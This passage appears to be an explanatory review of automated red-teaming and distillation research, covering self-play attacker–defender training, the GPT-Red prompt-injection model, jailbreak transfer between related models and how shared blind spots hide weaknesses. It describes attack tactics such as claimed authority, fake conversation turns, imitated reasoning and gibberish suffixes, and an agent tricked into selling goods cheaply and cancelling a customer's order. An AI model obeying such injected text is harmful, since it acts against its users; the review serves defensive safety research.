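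*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that carry out tasks. The student became more likely to choose destructive actions when its instructions were ambiguous, but it still mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. Its scores on general ability tests stayed about the same.

Distillation can pass on caution too. *Imprinting* (2026) found that student models moved towards their teacher's behaviour, whether the teacher accepted harm or avoided it. This happened consistently with one family of teachers and less reliably with another. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), students became safer by learning from a teacher whose developers had built safety into its earliest training, but later training on enough harmful examples could undo the improvement.

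### When a student does not inherit a weakness

These traits affect a wide range of answers. Many blind spots are narrower and may pass to a student less easily, because the teacher's ordinary outputs may contain few examples of them. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, a behaviour that depended on a particular trigger did not pass to the student. But the teacher had learned it only weakly, so a stronger version might have passed.

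How a student learns also matters. *ErrOPD* (2026) studied students that write their own answers and learn from the probabilities the teacher gives each word. The researchers trained a teacher that wrongly cut lists short after the seventh item in 2.25% of samples.

| What training penalises | Student samples with the error |
|---|---|
| Giving too little probability to words the teacher might use (forward KL) | 99 of 6,400 |
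| Using words the teacher considers unlikely (reverse KL) | 0 of 6,400 |

A student with the second kind of training gets feedback mainly on what it already writes. If it almost never cuts a list short, it has little chance to learn that the teacher sometimes does. The agents in the A, B, C example failed to discover C for the same reason. Here, the limited feedback kept the student from learning a mistake, at least in a short training run.

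In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), student models became easier to attack after learning from a teacher's safe refusals. The paper suggests that distillation may have magnified small flaws in the teacher, and that the students may also have forgotten some of their earlier safety training. A drop in safety after distillation therefore doesn't by itself show that students inherited the teacher's flaws. If they did, they should fail on the same prompts as the teacher more often than other equally vulnerable models do.

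### Narrowing over generations

When each model learns from the previous model's outputs, rare kinds of output can disappear. Suppose a model gives a certain type of answer once in 1,000 outputs. A sample of 1,000 outputs will contain no examples of it 37% of the time. A successor trained only on such a sample has no examples to copy, and neither do later models trained only on the successor's outputs. The rock-paper-scissors pool lost scissors in much the same way.

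In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues called the resulting decline "model collapse". *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) summarises their simplest case, in which each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous generation's curve. The curve's width eventually shrinks to zero, so every sample is the same.

This assumes that synthetic data replaces the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found no collapse when researchers kept the original data and added synthetic data to it. Each new model still trains on the original data, so it relearns what earlier models lost, much as human games helped AlphaStar retain its openings.

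Keeping real data may not fully solve the problem. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites a later theoretical result in which some collapse persists even in a mixture of real and synthetic data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause harm, and emphasises keeping the share of real data high. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* distinguishes at least four phenomena, including errors that grow without limit and outputs that converge on a few types. An amount of real data that stops errors from growing might still be too small to preserve every rare kind of answer.

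This research mostly follows a single line of models, so it provides little evidence on whether separate models lose the same things. That would be more likely if their developers all used synthetic data from the same source.

### Do attacks carry over between related models?

Evidence about exploitable weaknesses comes mainly from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks developed on a publicly released model worked better on models adapted from it than jailbreaks developed on unrelated models did. This is good evidence that shared lineage can produce a correlated blind spot. But the adapted models inherited the original's weights, so the result doesn't show whether a model can acquire a blind spot from another model's outputs alone.

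*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) comes closer to answering that question. The researchers compared 20 open models from three families and measured how similarly each pair represented harmless prompts internally. Whenever two models were very similar, an attack's strength on one was a good predictor of its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses.

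They then trained students on harmless answers from teachers in other model families, using none of the teachers' answers to harmful requests. The students' internal representations became more like their teachers', and attacks that worked on a student became more likely to work on its teacher. Training on harmless outputs can therefore make two models more vulnerable to the same attacks, even if they do not share a starting point.

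This is the most direct evidence that training on outputs leads to shared exploitable weaknesses, but it comes from only three pairs of models. Its interpretation also depends on whether the attacks improved as much against unrelated models. If they did, the training may have made the students more useful for developing attacks in general, without giving them their teachers' particular weaknesses.

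A more decisive experiment would start with two equally capable teachers that have different known weaknesses. Researchers would train one copy of a student model on harmless answers from the first teacher, a second copy on harmless answers from the other, and a third on human-written answers. They would then test all three on the attacks that work against each teacher. If students inherit weaknesses through outputs, each student trained on a teacher's answers should be most vulnerable to the attacks that work on that teacher. Repeating the experiment with a student from another model family would show whether this inheritance requires a common starting model.

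## What happens when a language model is red-teamed by a copy or close relative?

Developers use language models to red-team other models because a model can write far more attacks than people can. The attacker is often a copy of its target or a model from the same family. If the two share a blind spot, the attacker may never try the attack that would expose it. The target then isn't trained against that attack, and the attacker's failure to find it looks like evidence that the target is safe.

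### The red-teaming game

An attacker model writes an input, a defender model responds, and a judge decides whether the response is a failure. Reinforcement learning then makes the attacker more likely to write inputs that cause failures, and the defender more likely to respond in ways the judge approves of. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the intended failure.

Some of these attacks are jailbreaks. Others are *prompt injections*, instructions that an attacker plants in material an agent reads, such as an email or web page, to make the agent act against its user's wishes.

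The attacker's attacks make up much of the defender's training meta. If mode collapse leads the attacker to keep writing a few types of attack even though others would also work, that part of the meta has collapsed.

The judge can also create a blind spot. If it doesn't recognise some kind of harmful answer, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the defender gets no penalty for giving it, so neither learns about it.

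### One model in both roles

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a simple request and rewrites it, making a harmful request look innocent or a harmless one look suspicious. The defender sees only the rewritten request. It loses if it gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so it can't win by refusing everything. Each role reasons privately before it writes, and a separate model, WildGuard, acts as judge.

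Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The theorem applies to a simplified game in which the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer, at least 0 for a safe one, and exactly 0 for a refusal. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's.

To prove this, suppose the two roles are at equilibrium but some prompt still gets an unsafe answer. The attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1, the lowest possible score. At equilibrium the attacker must already be doing at least that well, so the defender must be averaging −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything. It would gain by changing only its own policy, so this was not an equilibrium.

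Liu and colleagues state that the theorem does not guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium. This is a serious limitation for blind spots, because the theorem applies only at equilibrium, when the attacker has no better attack available, including among attacks it has never tried. But the attacker learns only from the attacks it tries during training.

"Safe" also means safe according to the judge. The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, while language models usually choose among several at random. Suppose a model answers a prompt unsafely 5% of the time, and its safe answers score 0.2 while its unsafe ones score −1. Its average score is 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.14. If other prompts already hold the defender's average score to 0, the attacker has no reason to send this one, and the occasional unsafe answer can survive at equilibrium.

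### How a fixed defender narrows the attacks

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a fixed defender to see what the attacker gains from an opponent that adapts. They used another language model to sort the attacks into 35 tactics.

| | Fixed defender | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks using the most common tactic | 86.3% | Under 30% |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

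Self-RedTeam's attacks scored 17.8% higher on a measure of semantic diversity than those of an attacker with a fixed opponent. That attacker returned to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, even when it started from unrelated requests.

A fixed defender never learns to stop a successful attack, so training does not push the attacker to find another. The Go adversaries also trained against a fixed defender, and they specialised too. A specialised attack was enough to show that KataGo had a weakness, but a developer who wants to train a defender needs many different attacks.

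An adapting opponent did not guarantee varied attacks either. Attacks were least diverse when Liu and colleagues kept self-play but removed the private reasoning. Yet a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way resisted attacks about as well as the version with reasoning. More varied attacks therefore do not necessarily produce a better defender, perhaps because some of the variety is only in subject or wording.

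### How much safer the defender became

Self-RedTeam cut attack success by up to 95% in models that already had safety training. That figure comes from an easy test, in which a Llama model's rate of harmful answers to undisguised requests fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Harder tests left more failures. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
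|---|---|---|
| Undisguised harmful requests | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| A fixed set of disguised requests | 74.2% | 37.2% |
| PAIR, which revises a prompt until it works | 21.8% | 10.8% |
| X-Teaming, which spreads a request over a conversation | 76% | 66% |

Self-RedTeam trains the defender only on single-prompt attacks, and the improvement was smallest against X-Teaming, which spreads each attack over several prompts. This fits the idea that the defender learned mainly about the kinds of attack it met in training. But such attacks may also be harder to stop, and the X-Teaming test used only 50 requests.

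Training against a changing attacker did help. The same model failed on 50.5% of the disguised requests when trained on a fixed set of attacks, and on 37.2% when trained with Self-RedTeam.

Attack success also fell when Liu and colleagues scored the answers with judges other than WildGuard, and Self-RedTeam still worked when they trained with a different judge. These results make it less likely that the defender just learned to exploit one judge's quirks, although several judges could still miss the same kind of harm.

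### Do shared weights weaken the attacker?

*The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) makes two objections to Self-RedTeam. The first is that the theorem's equilibrium may be useless. Suppose the attacker sends only requests to which no helpful answer can earn a positive score. The defender can then score at most 0, so it loses nothing by refusing everything. The attacker can't do better against a defender that always refuses, so this is an equilibrium. An ideal defender that refuses harmful requests and helps with all others can also be in equilibrium with this attacker. Both defenders score 0 against it, so the game's results can't be used to tell them apart.

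This is a fair criticism of the theorem, but Liu and colleagues' training penalises the defender for refusing harmless requests. Their 14-billion-parameter model answered 96.3% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, up from 95.6%. Refusal was a bigger problem in a Llama model whose safety training had been removed. After Self-RedTeam, it answered 80.6% of the harmless requests in another test, down from 99.2%.

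The second objection concerns the shared weights. If r is the defender's score, La Malfa and colleagues write the combined update to the model as the average of

r × [∇ log π(answer | attack) − ∇ log π(attack)]

where each ∇ log π term is the direction in which the weights must move to make that text more likely. When an attack fails, r is positive, so the safe answer becomes more likely and the attack less likely. When an attack succeeds, r is negative and both effects reverse. Because the two roles use the same weights, improving one also changes the other. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the updates collide and the model settles into a compromise in which attacker and defender are consistent with each other and the attacker puts little pressure on the defender.

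The formula alone doesn't show that this happens, so the objection depends on the experiments. Any attacker should give up attacks that fail. Whether the updates interfere depends on how much the two directions overlap, which the formula doesn't specify. The formula also omits the instructions that tell the model which role to play, and a language model can behave very differently under different instructions.

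La Malfa and colleagues froze the original model and trained two small LoRA adapters, one for the attacker and one for the defender, so that updating the attacker could not change the defender. They then tested each method's attacker on 100 harmful requests, first against the original model and then against the other method's defender.

| Attacker | Success against the original model | Success against the other method's defender |
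|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, 3 billion parameters | 18% | 6% |
| Separate adapters, 3 billion | 35% | 17% |
| Self-RedTeam, 7 billion | 9% | 6% |
| Separate adapters, 7 billion | 24% | 18% |

The separate attackers were clearly stronger. La Malfa and colleagues also conclude from the last column that Self-RedTeam's defenders are much more permissive, but those defenders faced the stronger attackers. It is fairer to compare how much each defender reduced its attacker's success relative to that attacker's success against the original model. Self-RedTeam's defenders reduced it by 51% and 25%, and the defenders with separate adapters reduced it by 67% and 33%. The advantage of separate adapters is modest, and with 100 requests per test it could be partly chance.

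On standard safety tests, the advantage of separate adapters disappeared as the models grew. With 3 billion parameters, the defender with separate adapters did better on all seven tests of harmful requests. With 7 billion, each method won three and they tied on one. With 14 billion, Self-RedTeam won five. Perhaps a larger model can keep the two roles apart more easily, or a small adapter limits what a larger model can learn. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because it changed both the separation of the roles and the number of weights that training could adjust.

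The separate attackers also used longer and more varied wording, but their attacks were about as similar in meaning as Self-RedTeam's. Separation seems to have made the attacks more effective without adding many new kinds. The two adapters use the same frozen model, so the attacker and defender are still close relatives.

### Separate models with different goals

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) go further with AdvGame, which trains two complete models that share no weights. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when instructed can't also be a safe defender.

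AdvGame also drops the zero-sum rule, under which the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly. That rule would let the attacker win by confusing the defender into writing nonsense, which is neither safe nor helpful. In AdvGame, the attacker instead has to make the defender treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. In the main version, the judge picks the better of two responses, because language models are more reliable at comparing answers than at scoring them individually.

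The table shows attack success against a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. GCG, in the last column, searches for strings of characters that look like gibberish to people but make a model comply.

| Defender | Fixed set of disguised requests | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 37.2% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame, judge compares answers | 4.7% | 7.2% | 25.3% |
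| AdvGame, judge scores single answers | 14.9% | 15.0% | 32.9% |

The last row is the closest to Self-RedTeam. Its better result against PAIR may come from separating the models, but AdvGame's different goals could also explain it. Changing how the judge works, which is unrelated to shared weights, made a further large difference.

AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam disappeared against GCG, whose attacks often contain gibberish. Paulus and colleagues deliberately kept their attacker close to readable text, so the defender had little or no practice with gibberish. Its advantage was therefore limited to attacks roughly like those the attacker could write.

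Paulus and colleagues also trained one defender against a learning attacker and another against an attacker that learned only to write in the right format. More attacks succeeded against the second defender, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that an improving attacker is more useful.

In each experiment, the attacker, defender and training judge came from the same model family. In the Qwen experiments, the attacker and defender started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the judge was a larger Qwen model. In the Llama experiments, the attacker was a version of the defender with its safety training removed, because the ordinary version refused to write attacks, and the judge was a larger Llama model. Paulus and colleagues used an unrelated judge, GPT-4o, for the main safety tests after training. It could catch harmful answers that the training judge had missed, but couldn't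 reveal attacks that the attacker had never written.

Results for Self-RedTeam also depend on who tests it. On one set of disguised requests, its 7-billion-parameter defender reduced attack success by 43% in Liu and colleagues' tests and 41% in Paulus and colleagues', but by only 19% in La Malfa and colleagues'. The three groups used different test settings, so small differences between these methods don't mean much.

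### GPT-Red and its many defenders

OpenAI used a much larger version of this game to train GPT-Red, a model that specialises in prompt injection. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that training the model took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent main models.

Each round of the game starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code:

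1. The system picks a defender, a goal for the attacker (such as getting private data sent out) and a place where the attacker may insert text.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, sees how the defender responds and revises it.
3. GPT-Red submits a final version. It earns nothing if it has changed anything that a real attacker could not control.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. It earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the task, while GPT-Red earns one for achieving its goal.

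A program can check many of these outcomes, for instance by looking for a secret code in the defender's answer. This reduces the risk that attacker and judge share a blind spot, although other checks still rely on language models.

In early experiments with a single defender, mode collapse often limited the attacker to a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against a defender that didn't learn were more prone to collapse and did worse against unseen defenders. Wallace and colleagues give no figures for either result.

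Adding many defenders, each resistant to different attacks, gave GPT-Red an incentive to probe each one for its particular weaknesses. AlphaStar's league used the reverse arrangement, with several exploiters looking for weaknesses in a main agent.

Wallace and colleagues illustrate the effect with an early version of GPT-Red that trained against nine frozen defenders. They took the attacks it developed against each defender and replayed them on the other eight. Many worked less well on the new defenders, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its target. The test didn't include an attacker trained against only one defender, so it can't show how much training against nine contributed to this adaptation.

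It also does not show that the nine defenders had different underlying weaknesses. An injection might fail on a second model because of its exact wording, even if a reworded version would succeed. Similarly, KataGo's adversary rarely beat Leela Zero, although the two programs shared a weakness. Many of OpenAI's models clearly shared some weaknesses. One style of attack, in which the planted text imitates the target's own reasoning, worked reliably on a wide range of them.

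GPT-Red's training does not seem to have gone in circles the way self-play does in the disc game. In a separate experiment, Wallace and colleagues pitted attackers against defenders from different stages of training. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every defender, including the early defenders.

### How GPT-5.6 did

OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its production models. Wallace and colleagues added GPT-Red's attacks to the reinforcement learning for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and then ran several tests.

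| Test | Source of the attacks | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks | GPT-Red | The most effective half of its attacks | More than 50% and up to 89% resisted, across both held-out tests |
| Held-out tasks | GPT-Red | Some sets of tasks, and all agentic coding | As above |
| Red-teaming exercise | GPT-Red, writing new attacks | Scenarios from a 2025 public competition | Under 4% succeeded |
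| Competition attacks | People, in 2025 | The human-written attacks | None succeeded, apart from one grading error |

The first two tests are demanding because GPT-5.6 trained only on the less effective half of the attacks and had no injection practice in agentic coding. Some of what it learned carried over to stronger attacks and other kinds of work. But it resisted only 50–89% of the attacks, so it was far from secure against them.

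The exercise gives a more favourable result. GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-5.6 did not have the additional safeguards that protect OpenAI's products. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less often against each new model from GPT-5.3 onwards. However, GPT-5.6 had already been trained against GPT-Red's attacks, so the exercise tested it in new scenarios but against a familiar attacker.

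KataGo's defences stopped familiar adversaries but not retrained ones, which suggests that retraining the attacker could matter a lot. GPT-Red revised its attacks during the exercise, but that is not the same as learning from many rounds of play against GPT-5.6. Freezing GPT-5.6 and training a new attacker against it would be closer to the Go experiment. Wallace and colleagues expect more robust models to help them train stronger attackers, so a later version of GPT-Red may provide this test.

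### What a related attacker might miss

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, which was also among the defenders it trained against. GPT-5.6 is the next model in the same series. Related models often make the same mistakes, so GPT-Red may have overlooked attacks that an unrelated attacker would find. This is an inference, since none of these studies compares attackers from different families while keeping the rest of the training the same.

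Shared lineage could also help the attacker, because a related model may be better at predicting what will mislead its target, and especially at imitating the target's reasoning. It might find some weaknesses faster than an unrelated attacker would but miss others completely. A high success rate shows only that it is good at finding some weaknesses, and does not measure how many it misses.

There is some evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are not limited to its own family's habits. It beat human red-teamers on the competition scenarios when both attacked GPT-5.1. It also manipulated an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, without full knowledge of the model or software behind it. GPT-Red changed a price, ordered an expensive item and offered it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. But Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find new scenarios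 or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

GPT-5.6 resisted all of the human-written attacks. This is the best evidence that it is robust to attacks other than GPT-Red's, because these attacks came from people rather than a related model. If GPT-Red had missed a common type of human attack and GPT-5.6 were vulnerable to it, some of them should have worked.

But the people who wrote the attacks in 2025 had never seen GPT-5.6 and could not revise the ones that failed against it. The test therefore measured how well unchanged attacks transfer, and it could have missed a weakness that a person could exploit by adapting them. It also covered only injections that arrive through an agent's tools.

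OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 says that expert humans and external testers also looked for gaps in the model's safeguards, using a range of approaches. People who can adapt to the model are a better check on shared blind spots than old attacks are. OpenAI also reports spending more than 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests. That search doesn't directly test resistance to prompt injection, and its size alone doesn't show how varied the attacks were.

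Outside researchers can't easily run GPT-Red on unrelated models or compare its attacks with their own because OpenAI decided not to release it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less practice with jailbreaks, images and attacks that unfold over several messages. GPT-5.6's results are therefore strongest for text injections that arrive in a single piece.

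## How can a red team find weaknesses that it shares with its target?

Suppose five language models red-team the same system, and each misses 10% of its weaknesses. If their misses are unrelated, all five miss 0.1⁵ of the weaknesses, or 1 in 100,000. But if half of each model's misses are shared by all five, together they miss about 5%, which is 5,000 times as many.

| Number of testers | Missed by all if misses are unrelated | Missed by all if half are common |
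|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

A second tester of the same kind is worth having, but the third, fourth and fifth add almost nothing. An outsider whose misses are unrelated to theirs would help far more. Even if the outsider also missed 10% of weaknesses, it would find nine tenths of the 5% that the five had missed, leaving 0.5%.

### Shared misses in practice

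In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) asked ten inexpensive models to find 95 known security flaws in open-source software. With four attempts at each flaw, the best model missed 30 and the worst missed 57. All ten missed the same 11 flaws, whereas multiplying their miss rates gives an expected 0.03 flaws if their misses were unrelated.

Some flaws are harder to find than others. Nine of the 11 flaws that all ten models missed were in C code, where a typical model found only 31% of the flaws. But if ten unrelated testers each missed 69% of the 45 C flaws, they would have only about one missed flaw in common. The gap between one and nine could come from other differences in difficulty, or from shared blind spots, since five of the ten models came from OpenAI.

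The true number of shared misses is probably higher. AISLE, the company behind the benchmark, found all 95 flaws with its own AI systems, so the list can't include a flaw that every AI system misses. Any count based on known weaknesses similarly leaves out those that nobody has found.

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago, when they tried to make systems more reliable by running several separately written versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which such versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Programmers with similar training may misread a specification in the same way. Researchers later found that using several versions could still be more reliable than using one.

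Shared misses also make it risky to estimate the number of undiscovered weaknesses from how much two testers' findings overlap. In *ExploitGym* (2026), models tried to turn software flaws into working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both succeeded on 91 targets, while only Mythos Preview succeeded on another 56 and only GPT-5.5 on another 26. GPT-5.5 broke 91 of the 147 targets that Mythos Preview broke, or 62%. If the 117 targets GPT-5.5 broke in total were also 62% of all the breakable targets, there would be about 190. But other models and longer runs brought the number of broken targets to 239.

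### Four tests for shared weaknesses

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed outside baseline | A decline that doesn't show in results against training partners | Any weakness the baseline doesn't exploit |
| A freshly trained attacker that never met the defender | Weaknesses left after training against familiar attackers | Weaknesses that old and new attackers both overlook |
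| A grid of every attacker against every defender | Which side changed, and which weaknesses several defenders share | Kinds of attack that nobody in the grid uses |
| Attackers from other model families | Weaknesses that the target's relatives overlook | Weaknesses that all the families overlook |

Testing against a fixed baseline takes the least effort of these methods. Singh recommends doing this regularly during any self-play training, after a random opponent exposed the collapse in *Territory Paint Wars*. For a language model, the baseline could be a set of attacks that people wrote before the model's training began.

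However, a good result against a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, standard attacks worked 2% of the time and adaptive ones 96%.

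A newly trained attacker is a harder test than an old one. For example, new adversaries kept beating KataGo after the old ones had stopped working. But even new attackers may overlook the same attacks if a developer starts them all from the same language model. Starting one from a different model family would make the test more informative.

### Why a falling attack success rate is ambiguous

Suppose an attacker and a defender train together for six months, and the attack success rate falls from 40% to 10%. The defender may have improved, or the attacker may have settled into a narrower range of attacks. Testing each against an older version of the other helps distinguish these explanations. The numbers below are invented.

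| What happened | Old attacker against new defender | New attacker against old defender |
|---|---|---|
| The defender became more robust in general | 10% | 40% |
| The attacker became worse | 40% | 10% |
| The attacker narrowed, and the defender learned to block its favourite attack | 30% | 40% |

In the last case, the old attacker's wider range of attacks reveals how little the defender has improved. But the grid can't show whether the defender resists a kind of attack that neither attacker used.

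A fall in the attacker's success rate can also be temporary. In one of their smaller self-play experiments, Wallace and colleagues saw the rate dip whenever the defender learned to block a strategy and recover when the attacker found another. If the rate falls and stays low, the defender may be robust, or the attacker may have stopped finding new strategies.

When a fixed attacker succeeds less often against newer models, a change in the attacker can't be the cause, but the models may have learned to resist only that attacker's usual methods. This may explain part of GPT-Red's falling success against successive OpenAI models, because OpenAI had used attacks from GPT-Red or its precursors in training every main model since GPT-5.2.

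Changes in measurement can also produce a fall. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers can compare attack success rates only if the rates accurately estimate comparable quantities. The number of attempts matters a great deal, since an attack that works 5% of the time has about a 72% chance of working at least once in 25 independent attempts.

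A real example comes from the 2025 public competition that produced the human-written attacks GPT-5.6 later resisted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts, yet participants broke the model in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). Both figures are correct, but a developer who switched from the per-scenario rate to the per-attempt rate could report a large improvement without changing the model.

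### Replaying attacks across model families

Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all 13 participating models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tested a robust model only with attacks from weaker ones could easily conclude that it was safe.

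The attacks that beat Opus 4.5 may simply be very good attacks, so their success elsewhere isn't evidence of shared lineage. There is slight evidence of a family weakness. Attacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the only ones from another model to succeed more than 10% of the time on Opus 4.5, while those from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 succeeded 1–5% of the time. But Sonnet 4.5 was also harder to break than those three, so its attacks may have been stronger. Attacks from Claude Haiku 4.5, another close relative, succeeded at most 10% of the time.

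Using models from several families seems to find more weaknesses. In Simecek and colleagues' tests, four attempts by the best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, while one attempt by each of the four best models found 68 on average. The gain was small, but it came even though two of the four models were from OpenAI and three were weaker than the best one.

Using a variety of models was also inexpensive. Twelve attempts split among three cheaper models found 70 flaws for $66, while four attempts by the best model found 65 for $128. The extra attempts probably helped as well as the variety.

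### People and automated attackers

Human red teamers share no lineage with the target, and they can notice when an attack fails for a reason they didn't expect. Studies comparing them with automated attackers have reached different conclusions about which is better, partly because the studies measure success differently.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because up to about 500 of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. The human advantage therefore came largely from having many different people.

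The automated search also produced no kind of attack that Nasr and colleagues considered completely new. It may have been recombining ideas from its language model's training data. People rely on published techniques too, but in a large group somebody is more likely to try something else.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite ranking on a public platform with 30 challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Only 5.2% of users automated their attacks, and they may have been more skilled than the rest, so automation may not explain the whole difference. People working manually were often faster on challenges that required creative reasoning.

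GPT-Red also found more successful attacks than people did in its own test. Together, these results suggest that a good automated attacker now outperforms most individuals, but not that it finds everything a large group would. A developer who replaces people with an automated attacker could miss unusual attacks that only a few people discover, even if the attacker's average success rate is higher.

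Human red-teaming doesn't have to be expensive. The 2025 competition offered $40,000 in prizes and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or less than $5 in prize money per attack. The full cost was higher, because that figure excludes the platform, the computing and the unpaid time of most of the 464 participants.

Human red-teamers may become less useful as models improve. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers therefore forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective against future models. They represented a person's capability by a fixed exam score and assumed that people attack much as the tested models do. People who learn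 new methods or use AI tools could do better than forecast.

### Searching for new kinds of attack

A red team can also reward an automated attacker for variety. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, makes a grid of harm types and attack styles, then searches for a successful attack for each cell. This prevents the search from repeating one successful style. But people choose the categories, so a kind of attack that nobody thought of may not fit any cell.

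*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) applies a similar idea to prompt injection. Its attacker works through a list of 34 techniques, such as claiming authority, inventing a fictional setting or switching languages. The table compares this attacker with Climbing the Hill and PIMiner, two attackers built for a high success rate, when the target is the open model Qwen3.6-35B.

| Attacker | Techniques with at least one success | Scenarios broken with the same computing budget |
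|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 21 of 34 | 84% |
| PIMiner | 22 of 34 | 57% |
| AutoPI, refining one strong attack | 20 of 34 | 68% |
| AutoPI, trying every technique | 31 of 34 | 43% |

The attacker with the highest success rate also used one of the narrowest ranges of tactics. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks included a claim of authority, so a defender trained only on its attacks might learn little more than to distrust such claims.

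AutoPI's lead in variety is smaller than it appears in the table. AutoPI writes its attacks from the same list that Damianakis and Psounis use to count techniques. When they compared 98 successful attacks from each attacker, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner covered 20.4. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the list, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI over all scenarios combined, but AutoPI led on the harder ones.

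AutoPI used a copy of the target, Qwen3.6-35B, to write its attacks. The list can make such an attacker try techniques it would otherwise neglect, but can't ensure that it uses them well. Three techniques succeeded for a rival but never for AutoPI. AutoPI may have used them badly. It also stopped at the first success in each scenario, so it may have broken the relevant scenarios with other techniques before trying these three.

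Other results cited by Damianakis and Psounis suggest that variety matters to the defender:

- In a Google test, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker could use only one technique, which plants fake turns of conversation, the model resisted in 36%. The general attacker had evidently not made full use of that technique.
- In work on a defence called ReTA, researchers trained a model on additional attacks that mostly followed two templates. An unfamiliar kind of attack then succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%.

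An attacker rewarded for variety can learn to exploit the reward, for instance by changing the wording of an attack without changing how it works. Google therefore rewards its attacker for new ways of manipulating a model rather than new phrasing. The result then depends on the judge that decides what counts as new. If that judge is a model related to the attacker and the target, all three may miss the same differences.

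### Outside assessors and the tools they use

Outside assessors have less reason than a developer to stop looking when the results are good, and they may think of attacks that the developer's staff have not considered. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

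Independent assessors can still miss the same things as developers. If assessors use the developer's own model to write attacks, they may share that model's blind spots. Since METR works with both companies, its methods could also leave the same gap in both assessments.

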